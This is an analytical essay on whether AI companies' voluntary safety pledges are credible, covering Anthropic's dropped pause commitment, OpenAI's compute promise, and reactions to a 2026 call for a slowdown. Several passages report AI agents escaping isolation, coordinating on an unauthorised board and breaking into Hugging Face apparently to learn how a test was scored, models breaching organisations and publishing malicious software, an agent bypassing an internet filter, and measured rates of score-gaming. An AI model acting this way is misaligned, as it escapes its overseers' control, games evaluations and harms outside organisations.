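The institute is a party to this debate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the institute's indicators records whether a company answered its survey, and another whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists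 agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose credit simply for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their model weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

These objections affect the grades more than they affect the finding about weakened pledges, because anyone can check that finding by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework. But the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company's practices are poor or just poorly disclosed.

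Campaigners also publish lists of broken promises, but these often include other kinds of inconsistency. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* sets Anthropic's reported promise not to advance the state of the art beside its claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed competitors' models. If Anthropic made that promise, this is evidence of a breach. *Artificial Guarantees* also criticises Sam Altman for warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" and later describing his worst fear as harm to the industry. He may have changed his mind or his message, but neither statement was a promise.

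### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that a model would need once it could cause certain kinds of harm. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the safety procedures.

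In 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, "I think our commitments have held up pretty well," and contrasted this with the behaviour of some other companies (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The policy had not yet required much. Amodei said Anthropic's models were still at level two, where the risks are comparable to those of other technologies.

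Anthropic had also admitted some small lapses. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, it applied level-three safeguards for the first time. That same month, it narrowed the level-three security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company published each change, and none was large, but thezvi has a point that the requirements changed somewhat when they were inconvenient.

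Applying level three still tested the policy, and Anthropic largely passed. Anthropic wrote that it had built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because of the policy, at a reasonable cost to the business. Higher levels would have cost much more, and the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, before reaching them. This record resembles that of Tomz's fair-weather borrowers, who pay their debts as long as times are good.

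Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause and turned several of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models every three to six months. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it described as nonbinding.

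Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone, the political climate had turned against regulation, and its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

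One rule had come close to taking effect in the weeks before the change. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which Williams and Freund describe as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic added that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. If a model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed this requirement. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

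### Honest revision or a promise that never bound

Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its own safeguards: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge but use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that keeps a rule it does not intend to follow has a reason to understate the danger. The old policy gave Anthropic a similar reason, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

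Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* maintains that the text of Anthropic's old policy had always allowed for revision. A commenter on the post reports that Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they should hold Anthropic to it. If both accounts are accurate, people relied on a firmer promise than the company had written down.

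One way to judge between the two views is to ask which of Anthropic's reasons were new. Anthropic seems not to have expected biological risk to be so hard to measure, and that difficulty would have troubled even a company that fully intended to pause. But Anthropic had anticipated in 2023 that a reckless competitor might force it to loosen its restrictions, and had written an exception for that case. A promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, so withdrawing it for that reason suggests that Anthropic would not have kept it when it was most needed. Williams and Freund themselves had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

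A company that announces a change to its commitments and takes the criticism is more likely to report its next change truthfully. An official could therefore reasonably trust Anthropic's reports more, even while trusting its promises to make sacrifices less.

The new policy has a short record. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals: launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how it retains data. It chose both goals and judged for itself that it had met them. That month it also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as it did with general releases in November.

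### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over the next four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power. The same month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

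That summer, OpenAI told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team's. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had set the computing power aside for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than safety work in general. Under the later reading, OpenAI could also count work on making its existing products safer toward the promise.

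The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, used 100 units in the first year, and doubled its use each year after that. It would use 1,500 units over four years, and could keep its promise with 20 of those units, or 1.3% of the total. Without figures for how OpenAI divides its chips, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept even this smaller promise.

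If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI had the chips to keep its promise but chose to use them for something else. The company may have been short of computing power, but a promise to reserve a share of it matters only when there isn't enough for every use.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several companies' frameworks let them relax their safeguards if a competitor does not match them. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", in which a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It said that in such a case it would also press the US government to regulate.

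OpenAI added a similar clause in *Our Updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that frameworks across the industry no longer require companies to apply them strictly when competitors fall short.

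There is a sensible argument for these clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company that holds back its own model may prevent little extra harm and lose customers to a less careful developer. But the extra harm may be significant if the company's model is more capable or reaches many more users.

The clauses also make each promise depend on the least careful competitor. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in the next year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If the company would use its exception whenever it could, there is at most a 41% chance that it will keep its promise through the year, even if it is sincere. Once one company relaxes its safeguards, the others may have grounds to do the same.

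Companies have attached similar conditions to their support for a pause. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The institute points out that each statement depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms they could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

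### Losing control of their own systems

During a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own to complete tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

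Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the attack to happen, so it is mainly evidence about the company's competence. The delay in tracing it adds to that evidence. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, but the company did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A promise to halt a dangerous system is of little use while the company that made it does not know what the system is doing.

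Anthropic had comparable failures. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

An observer should consider both whether a company will try to keep a promise and whether it can. If an official is 90% sure that a company will try, and thinks it has a 60% chance of succeeding if it does, the official should give the promise a 54% chance of being kept. Being certain that the company will try would raise that only to 60%.

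Military use raises a similar problem, because a company cannot reliably enforce limits on how a customer uses its model if it cannot see that use. Anthropic prohibits the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, when journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

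Incompetence is not always easy to tell from unwillingness, because companies choose how much to spend on isolating their agents and how soon to test them. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. If a company keeps to such a schedule after its agents have escaped, later escapes result partly from its own decision.

Recent test results suggest that some developers have become better at preventing models from exploiting loopholes to get a good score without doing the task, which is close to what the agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have been attempting. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models do this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested.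 The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures do not directly measure how well a company can contain an agent that misbehaves anyway.

### Pauses, delays and lost contracts

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack with several pauses. In August it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Later that month it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not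 reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), by Reuters.

These acts deserve more weight than a promise, because OpenAI gave up training time and a planned product while its competitors carried on. But an opportunistic company might have done much the same, because it would have wanted to reassure customers and officials after a public failure, and because a model that ignores its limits is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The delay was also short. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. A longer delay with no recent scandal to explain it would have been stronger evidence of commitment.

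The September escape also makes the August pause look less effective. OpenAI had presumably judged its controls good enough when it resumed training, and an agent got around one of them within a month. OpenAI may have misjudged them or hurried, and outsiders would need its internal records to know which.

OpenAI has started to act on another of its September promises, to admit embedded evaluators. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that it has allowed "at least some form" of this, which leaves open how much of the promise it has kept.

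Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was a Pentagon contract. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company lost it after refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. Because an opportunist would have had good reason to take the money, the refusal is better evidence than published policies that Anthropic will keep its stated limits on surveillance and weapons. It is weaker evidence that the company would pause development, because after a pause it might no longer be among the leading developers.

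The pause in general releases that Amodei reported on 30 November came 11 days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The new shareholders could lose money if the pause continues, so pausing is more expensive than it would have been a year earlier. A suspicious observer could reply that the company waited to pause until it had its investors' money.

### A comparison with the chemical industry

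The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical companies later adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Members promised to follow 106 management practices in areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. For years the programme had no independent inspections and no explicit penalties for members that broke their promises.

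*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. The paper concludes that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

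A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It found that taking part in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners did not take part. Pollution fell across the industry as a whole, so members were improving, but by less than they would have outside the programme.

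In the AI industry, by contrast, the companies that signed the White House commitments first and those in the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than the other signatories. But Wang and colleagues graded only companies that had signed, and they measured what those companies published. Responsible Care might also have looked successful if researchers had judged it by what its members published.

American law required large plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined the programme, which made it possible to compare members with non-members. AI companies have no equivalent duty to report a common measure of harm or near misses, so nobody can yet compare companies that signed a pledge with similar companies that did not.

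## How different audiences read the September 2026 call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. By Monday, rival executives, investors, President Trump and China's foreign ministry had all responded. They were judging the same essay and had access to the same public record of Anthropic's conduct, so their disagreements came largely from what each wanted or feared.

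In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that misbehaved in the same way could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that spending an extra year or two on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

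The idea of a slowdown had support inside the companies before their leaders took it up. Amodei's title echoed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help slow development.

### What Amodei promised and what he asked of others

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law hindered such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

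Anthropic took on only the first step by itself. The other two were proposals for what companies and governments should do together, not promises Anthropic could break.

Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's more advanced one. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he described four levels of cooperation with China later in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

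Admitting embedded evaluators would require Anthropic to spend some money and give up some secrecy, but it would not by itself delay a model. A slowdown would be a greater burden, but Amodei argued that coordination would spare companies most of it. They would gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This made the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also made their support weaker evidence that they were sincere, since an opportunistic company could back a slowdown that did not set it back against its rivals.

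Readers disagreed about what Amodei had proposed. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that four leading American companies had endorsed a potential pause. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert preferred "pacing" to "pause" but argued that nobody can measure the frontier, a doubt about competence that would remain even if every company were sincere. If he is right, a company could exceed an agreed pace without anyone being able to prove it, so the threat of a penalty would do little to deter it.

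### How competitors responded

Sam Altman replied the same day. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Amodei had asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors to coordinate. On Sunday Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

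Altman's promise to let in outside evaluators does not show that he expected Anthropic to keep its own promise. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company two months earlier, so OpenAI would have looked bad if it had refused evaluators just after its main rival had invited them in. OpenAI could also stop admitting them if Anthropic did. A promise to slow down before Anthropic did would have been better evidence of trust, but Altman did not make one in his reply.

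Elon Musk endorsed the call in three words, "Dario is right." He had once been a vocal critic of Anthropic, so his praise was more surprising than Altman's. But he had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so he had wanted slower development for years. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he backed no particular policy. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also agreed that the pace should slow.

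Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, accepted part of the plan. He supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms that would make the proposals "more than just talk", but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI and that open models should thrive alongside closed ones. Open models, also called open-weight models, have weights that anyone can download. They are generally cheaper, and customers can adapt them to their own data. Olson lists Nadella and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, among the business leaders who have embraced open models. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan* reports that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft warned against restricting them. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, so it has a commercial reason to want many developers and no limit on how fast they work.

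Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example is evidence that one company can delay one launch, but it is weaker evidence that companies would keep doing so as a rival pulled ahead, the situation that worried Amodei.

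### The charge of regulatory capture

The technology investor Gavin Baker came close to accusing Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them in their own favour. Olson reports that Baker called Amodei surely sincere but thought the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker added that he did not want a few humans in control of intelligence.

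David Sacks had repeatedly dismissed the push for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley both argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve those labs' lead. Reports differ on Sacks's position at the time, with Olson describing him as a White House AI advisor and a top administration official, and CoinGape as the former White House crypto czar.

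A slowdown could favor the leading companies in two ways. A limit on speed would stop slower companies from catching up, while the leaders went on selling the best products. Rules also tend to burden small companies more. If compliance costs $100 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 20% at one that earns $500 million.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the fullest case that Amodei's plan would create a cartel and stifle new companies with rules that only rich ones can afford, though it grants that he may have some benevolent intentions. It also raises the evaluators' financial and personal ties to Anthropic, which would matter if the labs were in effect choosing their own evaluators.

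Anthropic's earlier proposals partly address this. In June 2026 Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with a detailed regulatory framework. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below both financial thresholds would be exempt. A government agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, including Anthropic's own.

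Even with the exemption, a start-up would come under the rules just as it became large enough to threaten the leaders. Anthropic also proposed eventually replacing thresholds based on computing power with ones based on what a model can do. That makes sense for safety, since dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train, but it could bring smaller developers under the rules.

Trump asked when in the history of business an industry's leaders had sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answered with a theory the economist George Stigler proposed half a century ago, that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit. On this theory, leaders who ask for regulation expect to profit from it. But a general tendency cannot show what motivated Amodei, and his competitors' reactions fit the theory only in part. If a slowdown mainly protected the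 leader, companies behind Anthropic should have opposed it. Meta did, but Musk and Hassabis did not. They may have expected the slowdown to protect them too, or they may have believed the warning.

Those who make this charge seldom mention that it could also make Anthropic's commitment more credible. If Baker is right that the plan suits Anthropic's business, then Anthropic has a lasting reason to keep its part of the bargain, and observers should think it more likely to do so. But they could not learn about Anthropic's character from its compliance, because an opportunistic company would behave in the same way. This is a problem for a regulator who expects the company's interests to change, but not for one who wants only compliance.

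### Critics who accepted the warning

Some of Amodei's critics wanted stricter control than he had proposed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, welcomed the statement that commercial incentives make AI's risks worse. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

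The objection is a good one against the promise that Anthropic made alone. Evaluators can tell the public about a breach, but a company then loses only what customers, staff and investors choose to withdraw. The objection applies less well to Amodei's whole plan, because he also called on governments to require the other companies to admit evaluators. The American Conservative quotes him as writing that regulation was the most effective method of pacing. Karpf and Amodei therefore agree that the state should be involved, but differ over how much anyone should rely on the companies until it is.

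Amodei has been fairly consistent on testing. He recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to a Senate committee in 2023, and in June 2026 he asked for mandatory outside tests. His record on slowing down is more mixed. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only seven months before the essay. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and that the situation had since changed completely. An observer can accept this explanation and still notice that he became convinced by the argument for restraint when Anthropic was in the lead.

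Many people on the American left had begun to side with AI safety advocates before the essay appeared, according to the writer Jasmine Sun. She told ChinaTalk that they had long distrusted these advocates, whom they saw as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, but that the Hugging Face attack and growing anger about data centres brought the two groups together. She also said Senator Bernie Sanders did more than anyone to persuade the public that the danger was not a marketing tactic. If she is right, the attack and Sanders persuaded people whom years of industry warnings had not convinced.

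### The planned share sale

Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, when Amodei published his essay. Olson reported that the company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes a range of readings of the essay, beginning with "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". On this view, the warning that AI could soon take over the internet also advertised Anthropic as a company that builds AI.

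The sale can equally count as evidence of sincerity, because a slowdown could have damaged it. At those figures, a 10% fall in Anthropic's valuation would have cost its owners $200 billion, twice what the company hoped to raise. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the essay, which Olson attributed to investors wondering what a slowdown would do to economies that depended on AI for growth. The dip suggests that investors did not see the proposal as good news for the industry. But it does not show whether they expected Anthropic to lose, since a leading company can gain from rules that lower the value of the industry as a whole.

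Karpf proposed a different test in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the newsletter that introduced his article. He noted that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere leader in Amodei's position would delay the sale with probability 0.1 and an opportunist with probability 0.01. A delay would then raise an observer's belief that Amodei was sincere from 40% to 87%. But most sincere leaders would also go ahead with the sale, perhaps because they needed the money to stay at the frontier, so going ahead should lower that belief only to about 38%. Amodei therefore missed a chance to give strong evidence of sincerity, but his decision to go ahead is only slight evidence against him.

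In September, outsiders could not check the essay against what Anthropic was telling its future shareholders, because the company had submitted its draft prospectus to US regulators confidentially, as Outlook India reports. The critics and defenders who argued over the sale that week therefore did not know whether the prospectus contained a safety commitment or a warning that Anthropic might change its policies at any time. American law makes a company liable to investors for material false statements in a prospectus, a heavier penalty than embarrassment over an essay, so a safety commitment there would bind the company more firmly. Such a warning would help governments judge how much to rely on Anthropic's other statements.

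### Trump's rejection

Trump responded on Sunday, while visiting Ireland, by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. "Whoever wins AI wins," he added. Within days he called fear of AI a hoax. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

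These statements make two separate objections. The claim that the fears are a hoax is about honesty, and evidence could in principle answer it. Outside investigators had already published their findings on the Hugging Face attack. The claim about China does not depend on Amodei's honesty, because a president who believed the whole essay could still refuse to slow down if he thought losing the race would be worse than the risks of running it. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

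Trump also had an economic reason to oppose a slowdown. AI was one of the few reliable sources of American economic growth that year, according to Olson, and a slowdown might have made voters poorer before it improved safety. Olson also describes factions within his administration that feared giving the leading companies more power, so an official could favour AI oversight in general but oppose a version that came from Anthropic.

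### Beijing's objection to the terms

When a reporter asked about the essay on Monday, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* the day before was much harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that looked like a rational statement about safety but aimed to contain China.

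ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures that the editorial cited as evidence: the ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machinery to China, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security at AI companies to prevent the theft of model weights. Protecting weights was also one of the promises that American companies made to the White House in 2023, as a contribution to public safety. An official in Washington can see this protection as a sign of responsibility, while one in Beijing sees it as a way to deny China another technology.

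Stan describes another *Global Times* report in which three Chinese researchers developed the argument. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. If Beijing shares Liu's view, it will treat an American chief executive's proposal as close to government policy, even if the executive says he is speaking for himself.

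Doubts about motive appear in these responses, but Beijing had grounds to object without them. The essay itself contained the requests for restrictions, and Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. Reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount a proposal because a rival made it, may have hardened the response, but the terms were unfavourable enough to explain it on their own. Western commentators saw this too, and The Decoder had already used the words "Cold War playbook" in its headline about Amodei's June essay.

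Further proof of Amodei's sincerity would not have helped with Chinese officials, because he had also written about keeping China behind. An expensive gesture by Anthropic could have convinced them that he meant that too. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research body, described Beijing's difficulty: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

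The answer depends on what the restrictions do to China's choices. In the assurance game described earlier, each side got 4 from joint restraint, 3 from racing alone, 2 if both raced and 0 from holding back alone. If agreeing to stay behind reduces China's payoff from joint restraint by 1.5, holding back gives China at most 2.5, and it does better by racing even if it is certain that American companies will keep their word. But Amodei could reply that a country without advanced chips also gains less from racing. If the controls also reduce both of China's racing payoffs by 1, China would again hold back if it thought the chance of American restraint was at least two thirds. The credibility of the American companies affects China's choice only in this second case.

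The New Indian Express doubts that the second case is the real one. It cites a formal model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players race for an uncertain prize and may lose control of the technology. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the trailing player sprints to catch up. The newspaper argues that Amodei's essay assumes this outcome and tries to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, the trailing player stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more afraid. The essay gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. A plan based on the model would have reversed those proportions, though the model, like all others of its kind, rests on assumed payoffs.

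Some evidence suggests that such fear exists in China. The head of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence service, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The *Global Times* also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

Chinese engineers can distrust Anthropic for other reasons. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the day after Amodei's essay. Liu feared a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions. He wanted the most advanced systems to be open and cheap, and wrote of the American labs, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." He also said that slowing his work would achieve nothing, because other companies would build the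 same systems anyway. His complaint about concentrated control is closer to Baker's and Nadella's than to the foreign ministry's.

### The verdicts side by side

| Audience | Verdict | Reason given | Own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed and matched the pledge on evaluators | Shared concern about pace | Repairing trust after the Hugging Face attack |
| Musk, xAI | Agreed, without backing a specific policy | None beyond agreement | A competitor that could gain if the leaders slowed |
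| Nadella, Microsoft | Backed auditors, with a condition | Exclusion: a few companies must not control AI | Wants open models to remain available |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Saw no need for a joint slowdown | Competence: a company can delay its own launch | A company trying to catch up |
| Baker, investor | Thought Amodei sincere, distrusted concentrated control | Motive: the plan would help Anthropic | Investments in technology |
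| Sacks and Gurley | Opposed | Motive: capture that would freeze the leaders' position | Administration policy (Sacks), venture investments (Gurley) |
| Karpf, critic | Accepted the warning, rejected self-policing | Motive and consistency: the share sale went on | A long-standing public critic of technology executives |
| Lambert, AI writer | Preferred pacing to a pause | Competence: nobody can measure the frontier | A professional interest in AI development |
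| Trump | Rejected | Motive (a hoax) and the race with China | Economic growth and the American lead |
| China's foreign ministry | Objected | Exclusion: confrontation disrupts cooperation | Access to chips and a say in global rules |
| *Global Times* | Rejected | Motive and exclusion: containment presented as safety | State-run, and close to the official line |

Several of the harshest critics conceded that Amodei might be sincere. Baker did so outright, and Karpf and The American Conservative did so for the sake of argument or in part. Their disagreement was over who would gain money or power from the plan. A larger sacrifice by Anthropic would not have persuaded these critics, but different terms, such as protection for open models or penalties set by a government, might have persuaded some of them.

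Publications on opposing sides also accused Amodei of seeking a monopoly. The *Global Times* said he was using "regulatory monopolies" against China, and *The American Conservative* said he was building a cartel against American start-ups. Neither wants to help the other, so their agreement is a little more persuasive than two complaints from the same camp. But both relied on the same essay and the same obvious commercial interest, so their agreement is not independent evidence about his motives.

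### Public statements and private judgements

Everyone listed in the table was speaking to an audience. Altman had to reassure staff and regulators, Trump had to consider voters and a coming meeting with Xi Jinping, and the *Global Times* was writing for Chinese readers. Even a foreign ministry that privately welcomed a slowdown would have had reason to attack the chip controls, in the hope of getting them dropped from the terms of a deal.

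The governments' actions that month differed from their public statements. While the *Global Times* was attacking the essay, Reuters reported, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that American and Chinese officials planned to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September. Later that month, the two countries agreed on a dialogue about AI. Trump brushed aside calls to slow down, then signed the White House accord with six companies 16 days later. These events show that a government's public rejection was a poor guide to whether it would negotiate, though they don't prove that either government privately believed Amodei.

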